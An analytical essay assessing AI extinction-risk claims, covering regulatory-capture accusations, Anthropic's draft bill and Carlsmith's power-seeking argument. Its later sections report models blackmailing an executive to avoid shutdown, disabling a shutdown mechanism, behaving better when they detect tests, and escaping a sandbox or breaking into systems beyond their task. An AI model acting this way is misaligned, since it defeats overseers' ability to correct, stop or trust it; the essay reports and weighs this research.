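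The June ban gives a rough idea of what happened when the government took the danger seriously. A contract that let people bet on Anthropic's future share price fell 3.7%, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Only about $8.6 million was staked on the contract, too little to show much about how large investors felt.

The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 from 88% to 78%, but kept its middle estimate of the date in mid-December 2026. It thought an active government order would be awkward to disclose to investors, and expected this to cause more trouble than lost demand. Anthropic went public in November, a month before the middle estimate.

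The ban therefore did no obvious lasting damage to the company's finances. However, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus listed lost revenue and business disruption among the possible results of government actions.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Anthropic had predicted that other models would soon match Mythos. On December 1 the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the network in the April test, this one was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted any way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

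The models still had advantages that a real attacker would lack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result makes the institute's April reservation about well-protected systems out of date, at least for unmonitored networks.

Real attacks have also increased. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better models. The centre found nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly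 all of them.

This fits Anthropic's warning that AI would make attacks more frequent, but it doesn't show that withholding Mythos was necessary, because the attackers managed without it. The absence of novel attacks doesn't show that the precaution was pointless either. Glasswing's partners had been fixing flaws since the spring, and if that worked, there would be fewer novel attacks. Settling the question would require finding out how many of the flaws Mythos found would otherwise have been exploited by criminals.

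By December 2026 the main claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws on its own | Anthropic | Right, though its success against well-defended systems remained unproven |
| Such abilities will soon spread | Anthropic | Right; OpenAI's models did better within eight months |
| AI could make attacks more frequent and more destructive | Anthropic | Right about frequency; the British report does not show greater destructiveness |
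| Anthropic published too little evidence | Khlaaf | Right in April; outside tests have since confirmed the general ability, but not the thousands of flaws |
| The tests were easier than real attacks | Marcus | Right about the Firefox test and the simulated networks, wrong about the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux |
| Smaller models can do much of the same | Marcus, Schneier | Right for some simplified tasks; unsupported for complete attacks |
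| Mythos is only an incremental improvement | Marcus | Fair for average scores, misleading for complete attacks |
| Someone told the model to escape | Zitron | Right, as Anthropic had disclosed |
| The model did not break out of anything | Zitron | Wrong, by Anthropic's account |
| The scare raised Anthropic's valuation | Marcus | Unproven; sales growth is enough to explain the rise |

Anthropic was more accurate than its critics about what AI can do. The critics were right to ask for more evidence and to point out how artificial the tests were, but those who expected the concern to prove unfounded were wrong.

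### From hacking to extinction

A correct warning about hacking does not establish a risk of extinction. To wipe out humanity, an AI system would need far more than skill at breaking into computers. It would have to act against people persistently, keep running while they tried to stop it, and find a way to kill even those who live far from any network. Mythos provides little evidence about whether an AI system could meet these further requirements.

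The system card does contain one argument that applies to more advanced models, which is that better alignment does not guarantee safety if abilities grow faster. Anthropic judged Mythos to be the best-aligned model it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much more dangerous climbs. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by 50%.

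Anthropic also warned that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. That may be right, but nobody can check that forecast yet. In April, the company had a model it could test, and others could repeat some of the tests within weeks. Its success in that case is a reason to trust its reports of what its models do, but a much weaker reason to trust its staff's estimates of how likely a future model is to kill everyone.

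## Do the warnings win favourable rules or draw attention from present harms?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 also affected American politics. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in officials' statements and actions after the announcement. A company that can alarm a government may also be able to influence its policies. Some critics think the labs use fear of extinction to get rules that keep out competitors. Others think the fear helps the labs by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does.

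### How a licence could shut out rivals

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He was especially worried about proposals to make AI developers get a licence, as Best of AI's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023) reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also attacked the claim that AI threatens extinction, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

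The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument that June. He wrote that big companies would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", in a passage that Fudzilla (2023) quotes. His essay borrowed an idea from the history of Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned sincerely against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. On this view, companies could profit from AI regulation through such a cartel even if every researcher who fears extinction is honest.

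A licence can shut out small companies because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter pace, but it equals the entire sales of a start-up that brings in $20 million a year. Investors would foresee this and might never fund the start-up.

A licence might require the developer to watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users or shut the model down. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, can't do any of this once copies are running on other people's computers. A law with such requirements could therefore make open models illegal without mentioning them.

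But licensing also puts the large company at risk, since officials may delay or refuse its next model. The company gains only if weaker competition adds more profit than it loses to compliance costs and delays. This is doubtful for a frontier lab, because its most dangerous competitors are other frontier labs, which can also afford licences.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Dario Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor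 Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A leaked draft of a presidential order then blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The draft used this accusation to argue for overriding those laws, which would have freed the largest labs from them too.

The accusers also have interests. Andreessen and Sacks have invested in start-ups, and LeCun's employer competed with OpenAI by giving models away. These interests don't refute the accusation, but what the labs have lobbied for is better evidence of whether it is true.

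### What the labs lobbied for

Ng's theory fits the early record fairly well. In spring 2023 Altman recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability, although he also said he opposed regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023). Such a threshold would have applied to OpenAI before most start-ups, but it could have stopped those start-ups from catching up. But Altman also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its regulations became too burdensome, as the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out in Undark.

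In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train and required their developers to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents in the start-up world said it would hurt small companies and open models despite the threshold. If so, the bill would have done much of what Ng said big companies wanted, yet OpenAI and Google opposed it. Otherwise it would mainly have burdened the large labs, which opposed it as most companies would oppose a new regulation.

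Anthropic took a different position. Amodei described it in a December 2026 post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He thought Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. He spent weeks on the text, drafted alternative versions and wrote most of a letter asking for amendments. Other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called the governor. He also says that one investor made mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright.

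This is Amodei's own account of his conduct, written to answer a critic. But Anthropic's conduct fits a company that wanted some regulation and some influence over its terms. Anthropic would not have tried to soften the bill if it had wanted a barrier against competitors, and it could have joined the opposition if it had only wanted to avoid regulation.

Amodei gives a similar account of SB 53, the weaker California law of 2025. He writes that Anthropic had worked on a stronger draft, but the bill's author had to compromise until another large AI company would at least stay neutral. He says the law made stronger bills possible in other states, and that Anthropic played a key role in passing the country's strongest one, in Illinois. He had read academic work on regulatory capture while studying SB 1047, and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply the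 idea to AI makes almost no sense.

The two camps also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Andreessen had warned of a cartel of large AI companies, but his firm was now funding the same group as the president of one of the largest. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

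Mark Zuckerberg seems to have seen talk of extinction as a political threat as early as 2014, when he invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone it down. He brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would endanger the world. If frightening lawmakers reliably produced rules that suited big companies, he would have had less reason to worry.

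Warnings also seem to make politicians ask for stricter rules. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu repeated his call for a federal "kill switch" requirement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two AI bills Newsom had just signed lacked the kill switch requirement that SB 1047 had contained.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

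In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI regulation unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Many people who had considered the company an ally were dismayed.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

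The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court.

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, these included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The draft would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

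Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators and override many of the same state laws. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

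Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and objected to its instructions to judges. It would have required a court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might be harmed if the model stayed available. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop.

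Hashim's strongest objection is that the law could not adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter. That is a strange design for a company whose co-founder thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

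Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put only part of what the company wanted into legal language, after policymakers had asked to see it. He promised to revise the section on state laws. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the draft left the government's other national security powers in place. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. Cimino had compared an order to block a model with emergency orders over workplace hazards or chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He would let officials block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

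In December Amodei took responsibility for the draft and admitted it was a mistake to make it look like a complete bill and to override so much state law. He wrote that he had not read it because it was a quick effort and not a serious attempt to pass a law. He still defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will may get into the habit of approving them without much thought, while one that has to justify itself to a judge must do careful work.

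The government's sudden ban on Fable in June gives Amodei's argument some force, because a judge might have asked officials why they were banning a model for finding flaws that weaker models could also find. But courts would provide the same check if they reviewed an emergency order after it was issued, and a dangerous model wouldn't stay in use while lawyers argued. Amodei's argument also doesn't explain why the draft mentioned only the harm from blocking a model.

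### Which kind of capture?

Ng and Andreessen predicted heavy rules that only rich companies could satisfy. Anthropic's draft was light enough that small companies could have coped with it about as easily as Anthropic, because it would have let evaluators sell cheap audits and made it hard for the government to block anyone's model. The draft looks more like another kind of capture, in which a company that expects regulation helps write the rules and makes sure they suit it.

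Hashim and Mowshowitz both think business interests shaped the draft, and they point to Anthropic's experience with the Trump administration. Mowshowitz believes the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. If so, its self-interest was defensive. The government had taken Anthropic's best model off the market, which gave the company an obvious reason to want a judge involved.

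The warnings have given Anthropic a say in how lawmakers write the rules, but they have not yet won it a favourable federal law. Congressional offices asked the company for legislative text, and they would probably not have asked a company that had never talked about catastrophic risk. But the draft angered critics within days, and they judged it by the dangers that Anthropic itself had described. Amodei now says the company will support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

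### Harms that are already here

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender make a different complaint, that talk of extinction hides present harms. They had already said this about the 2023 pause letter. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in *Scientific American*. They wrote that talk of what AI might do one day diverts attention from what it demonstrably does now, and that this suits technology companies, according to the summary in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

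Ng feared that the warnings would produce too much regulation, while the AI Now Institute complained that they produce too little. Both could be right, but only about different laws. A company could want licences that keep out competitors and also want no regulation of how employers use its software.

Calo gave the fullest explanation of why distraction would be profitable. AI already makes errors, reproduces bias, helps governments and companies with surveillance, displaces workers and uses a lot of energy. Fixing these problems means hiring staff and spending money, which shareholders dislike. He predicted that worrying about extinction would require only vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer scientists. He thought most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were sincere, so his claim was mainly that companies benefit from the warnings.

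Calo's prediction about cost has not held up well. By 2026 the fear of dangerous AI had contributed to laws on disclosure and incident reporting, an 18-day ban on a product, and proposals for compulsory audits. That is still cheaper than paying for every harm on his list, but it costs much more than a few workshops.

The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI concern the kind of present harms that critics think the public should be watching. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says that it has built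 "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

The eight states sued five weeks after Coxon's post, when extinction was getting more attention than ever, so the debate evidently did not stop them. This is weak evidence that the warnings don't distract from present harms, because lawyers may have started work on the cases long before, and nobody knows how many states would have sued if extinction had been getting less attention.

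A law about catastrophes can easily miss harms of this kind. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not have blocked a chatbot for encouraging suicide, however many people died, because the deaths would not have come from a weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft left child-safety laws and most state liability rules in place, so similar suits could probably have continued. It is less clear whether lawmakers would still have had the time and interest to improve those laws.

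### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were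 within ten years, or how serious they would be. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They corrected because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if every effect were zero.

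If the distraction argument were right about individuals, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The results for the people who read the extinction headlines were as follows:

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (five-point scale) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
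| Seriousness (ten-point scale) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It appeared in the second experiment but not in the third, which was partly a replication. The published figures imply that the third experiment's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

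People also worried more about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but that both kinds would be about equally serious. They still worried more about immediate harms after seeing five alarming headlines.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The participants belonged to an online survey panel and answered right after one short reading, so the results are little evidence of what years of alarming news would do. Ratings are also a weak test of the distraction argument, because a person can rate every danger highly, while the argument is about choices, such as which bill a legislator works on this month. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

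### Legislators, grants and the price of a federal law

A survey of the public can't show how legislators spend their time, which research projects get grants or which experts governments hire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the Zurich findings count against a simple version of the distraction argument but don't settle whether the warnings affect institutions in these ways. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

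Governments have paid attention to the risk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as disinformation and child sexual exploitation material, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

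Calo argued that money and attention are finite, so any concern for extinction takes some of both away from other problems. That is true at a given moment, but the total can grow. In an invented example, a legislature spends 100 hours on AI, 90 of them on present harms. If extinction warnings cut that share to 70% but double the total, present harms get 140 hours. If the total stays the same, they get 70. Whether the warnings draw attention from present harms depends on which case is closer to the truth.

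Researchers could test whether the warnings draw attention from present harms by counting hearings, bills and enforcement staff before and after prominent warnings. They would need to study grants separately, because the effect may depend on the funder. A public research agency with a fixed budget may have to take money from studies of bias to pay for studies of rogue AI, but a rich donor who gives because they fear extinction might never have funded research on bias.

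One federal proposal, the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act, dealt mainly with the safety of models and the effects of AI on workers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

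The warnings could do more damage by leading Congress to override state laws than by distracting from present harms. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. People who fear a catastrophe may therefore have to give up state laws to get a federal one, which would benefit the labs even if every warning was sincere. The public's loss would depend on which state laws were overridden. Anthropic's draft spared those on child safety and civil rights, but a later compromise might override them too.

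## Is the risk of extinction itself overstated?

Even if every lab leader who warns of extinction did so only to win investors and favourable laws, AI would be just as dangerous. The danger depends on what future systems can do, what aims their training gives them and whether people can stop them.

Motives matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. If an executive would announce a 10% risk of extinction whether or not he had grounds for it, his announcement is worthless as evidence. But ignoring it only returns us to whatever we believed before he spoke, and gives us no reason to think the risk is lower than that.

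The less outsiders can check a claim, the more reasonable it is to be suspicious of it. They cannot examine whatever Evan Hubinger has seen inside Anthropic, so they must take his estimate that the risk is more than 10% within a decade largely on trust. A published argument requires less trust because readers can test each step themselves.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most explicit arguments of this kind in 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Carlsmith went to work for Anthropic in 2025. A suspicious reader could see a conflict of interest in these ties, but it is the same six-step argument he made before changing jobs.

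### Six steps and a multiplication

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers whether people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy or hacking. They would also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

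Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with a badly chosen objective would have a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to prevent anyone from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it, whereas a capable system with the wrong aims might work against the people trying to correct it.

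He gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have come true. The last column of the table shows which critics doubt each step.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Main doubters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | Zitron, Newport |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Few, since labs already sell AI agents |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look worth using | 40% | Seymour |
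| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Seymour, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Narayanan and Kapoor, Marcus |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Few |

The chance that all six come true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The product is about 5%. Models have improved so much since 2021 that someone might now treat the first step as certain, which raises the product to about 8%. Treating the second step as certain too raises it to about 10%. Those assumptions are a little generous to the argument, because today's models are still poor at the open-ended judgement that long plans require. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared.

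Small changes in the probabilities make a large difference to the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would give 12%, and lowering each by ten would give just under 2%. Nobody can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance at a step like the third. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

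He also lists ways the method could mislead. People rarely give any single premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to produce a lower number. The product also leaves out catastrophes that don't follow these six steps, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power. Both problems would make 5% too low. He also gives reasons it might be too high. He suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that his friends and colleagues are "*heavily* selected" for worrying about AI.

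Carlsmith estimated the chance that people lose power to AI by 2070, which they could survive, while Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Carlsmith's six steps don't support a figure as high as Hubinger's for an outcome so much worse and so much sooner.

### Can software without desires seek power?

If Seymour is right that language models have no goals of their own, the third and fourth steps seem mistaken, because a system without goals can't have the wrong goals.

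He may well be right that models want nothing, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system choose actions because they lead to some result. A chess program does this when it takes a careless opponent's queen. The result can come from the system's training or from a user's request. An agent told to finish a job can't finish it if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown may become part of its plan. Carlsmith points out that such a system could harm people because they stood in its way, without anything like hatred.

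Seymour's objection does count against the idea of a lasting scheme. Most models today work on one task and then stop, whereas a takeover would probably require a system to pursue the same objective for months and across many situations. Carlsmith lists short time horizons as one reason the fourth step might fail. However, labs are trying hard to build agents that work for longer.

### Blackmail in a made-up office

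In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that tested directly for such behaviour in 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, the model handled email for an invented firm and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

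The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers had left the compromising email where the model would find it and had made less harmful ways of avoiding the shutdown hard to find. Anthropic reported that it knew of no such case in real use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 had already described a similar test, in which the designers left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

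In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in fewer than 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The model may behave better when it detects a test, which would be alarming. But the runs may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached.

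Another test from 2025 shows that such results can easily mislead. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told OpenAI's o3 that its computer would shut down partway through a series of simple maths problems. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the shutdown and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made clear in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. The model had probably been following the wrong one of two conflicting orders. That is less sinister than an urge to survive, but it is still a problem because people often give unclear orders.

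OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research tried to train such behaviour away. In September 2025 they reported that o3's covert rule-breaking had fallen from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the retrained model also recognised tests more often, which could account for part of the improvement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) had listed among the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking that some systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in real use.

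The examples from 2026 are less contrived. According to its system card, early versions of Claude Mythos published details of a sandbox escape without being asked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking exercise. In both cases, people had given the models a risky task and the models went further than anyone wanted, though Anthropic found no sign that Mythos had a hidden goal.

In these tests, testers adjust a scenario until something goes wrong, so a figure of 96% is the rate of misbehaviour in that scenario, not in ordinary use. But the tests are relevant to Carlsmith's third step, because they show that current training doesn't reliably stop a model from using harmful means. He had also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless systems actively deceived their testers. Such testing is less dependable when models recognise that they are being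 tested.

The fourth step is still far off. According to Axios, people could lose control of AI only if it became much better at making long-range plans, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into systems in the real world and preventing people from switching it off. Models have shown parts of most of these abilities, usually in tests and for short periods. Nothing they have done on their own has caused damage anywhere near $1 trillion, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

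### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time to stay in control of AI. They distinguish what a model can do from what people let it do. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Hospitals, courts and power companies are slow to adopt risky software because mistakes have serious consequences and laws restrict its use. If AI spreads at this pace, they argue, its failures will appear gradually and people can correct them.

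They also distinguish intelligence from power. A highly intelligent system can do little harm without access to money, machines or weapons, and its owners can limit that access, monitor what it does and keep a person in charge of important decisions. If a system tended to seize resources during minor tasks, people would notice long before they trusted it with an electricity grid.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He expects early failures to scare people into acting, and he mentions nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that societies have held back. This is partly why he gives the fifth step a probability of only 40%. But he thinks correction could still fail if AI research became automated and progress moved faster than people could respond. It could also fail if safe systems cost more than risky ones, because careful companies would fall behind. A system might also behave well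 for years and misbehave only once it could do so without being stopped.

In autumn 2026, a rise in attacks by criminals using AI weakened the argument from slow adoption in one respect, because it showed that a hospital that refuses to use AI can still be attacked with it. The labs also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals do, and safety researchers worry most about the automation of AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed in July, warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

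Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, went further in September. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die" in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly dispute that anything like superintelligence is near.

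The disagreement is narrower than it used to be. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Both sides agreed that alignment was an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could match people at nearly everything, and that it would no longer be normal if it reached that level within a few years. They still disagreed about how soon it would get there.

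In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) accepts that AI's current abilities make it plausible for one system to design a better one, which then designs a better one still. But he argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. This counts equally against confident predictions of doom and confidence that progress will stay slow enough to manage.

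### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Gary Marcus doubts that even a very harmful AI system could kill everyone, because people live on every continent, differ genetically and are resourceful, so a war or plague that killed most of them would still leave survivors. In a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he says Jacob Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", but calls Coxon's account of the labs disconcerting and plausible. Josh Marshall, who wrote the article, takes up another of Marcus's complaints, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields it would supposedly come from, since training language models doesn't make someone an expert on, for example, pandemics.

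Safety researchers reply that ordinary disasters are a poor guide to the risk from AI because an AI system in conflict with humanity, unlike a plague, might seek out survivors. This only partly answers Marcus, since nobody has described how such a system would reach everyone in enough detail to check, and publishing a good description would be unwise.

The better reply is that the fifth step doesn't require anyone to die. Carlsmith discusses a comparison with chimpanzees, which still exist but whose fate depends on human decisions. He finds it suggestive but far from conclusive, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Still, existential risk includes permanent loss of control, and Marcus's point about survivors does not make that less likely.

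The difference between permanently losing control of AI and going extinct does count against the claim that AI will kill everyone. For illustration, if half of all permanent losses of control ended in extinction, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction. Anyone who quotes an estimate of existential risk as the chance that everybody dies is therefore overstating the risk of extinction.

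### Ball's objection to the question

Philip Ball writes that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", and he does not try to refute any particular step. He complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only respond with shock. Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who regrets "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI.

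This is fair criticism of the coverage. An interviewer could have asked Hinton which events he expected, in what order, and why nobody would stop them. But those questions would still need answers, and the fact that an industry has profited from publicising the six steps does not make them less likely.

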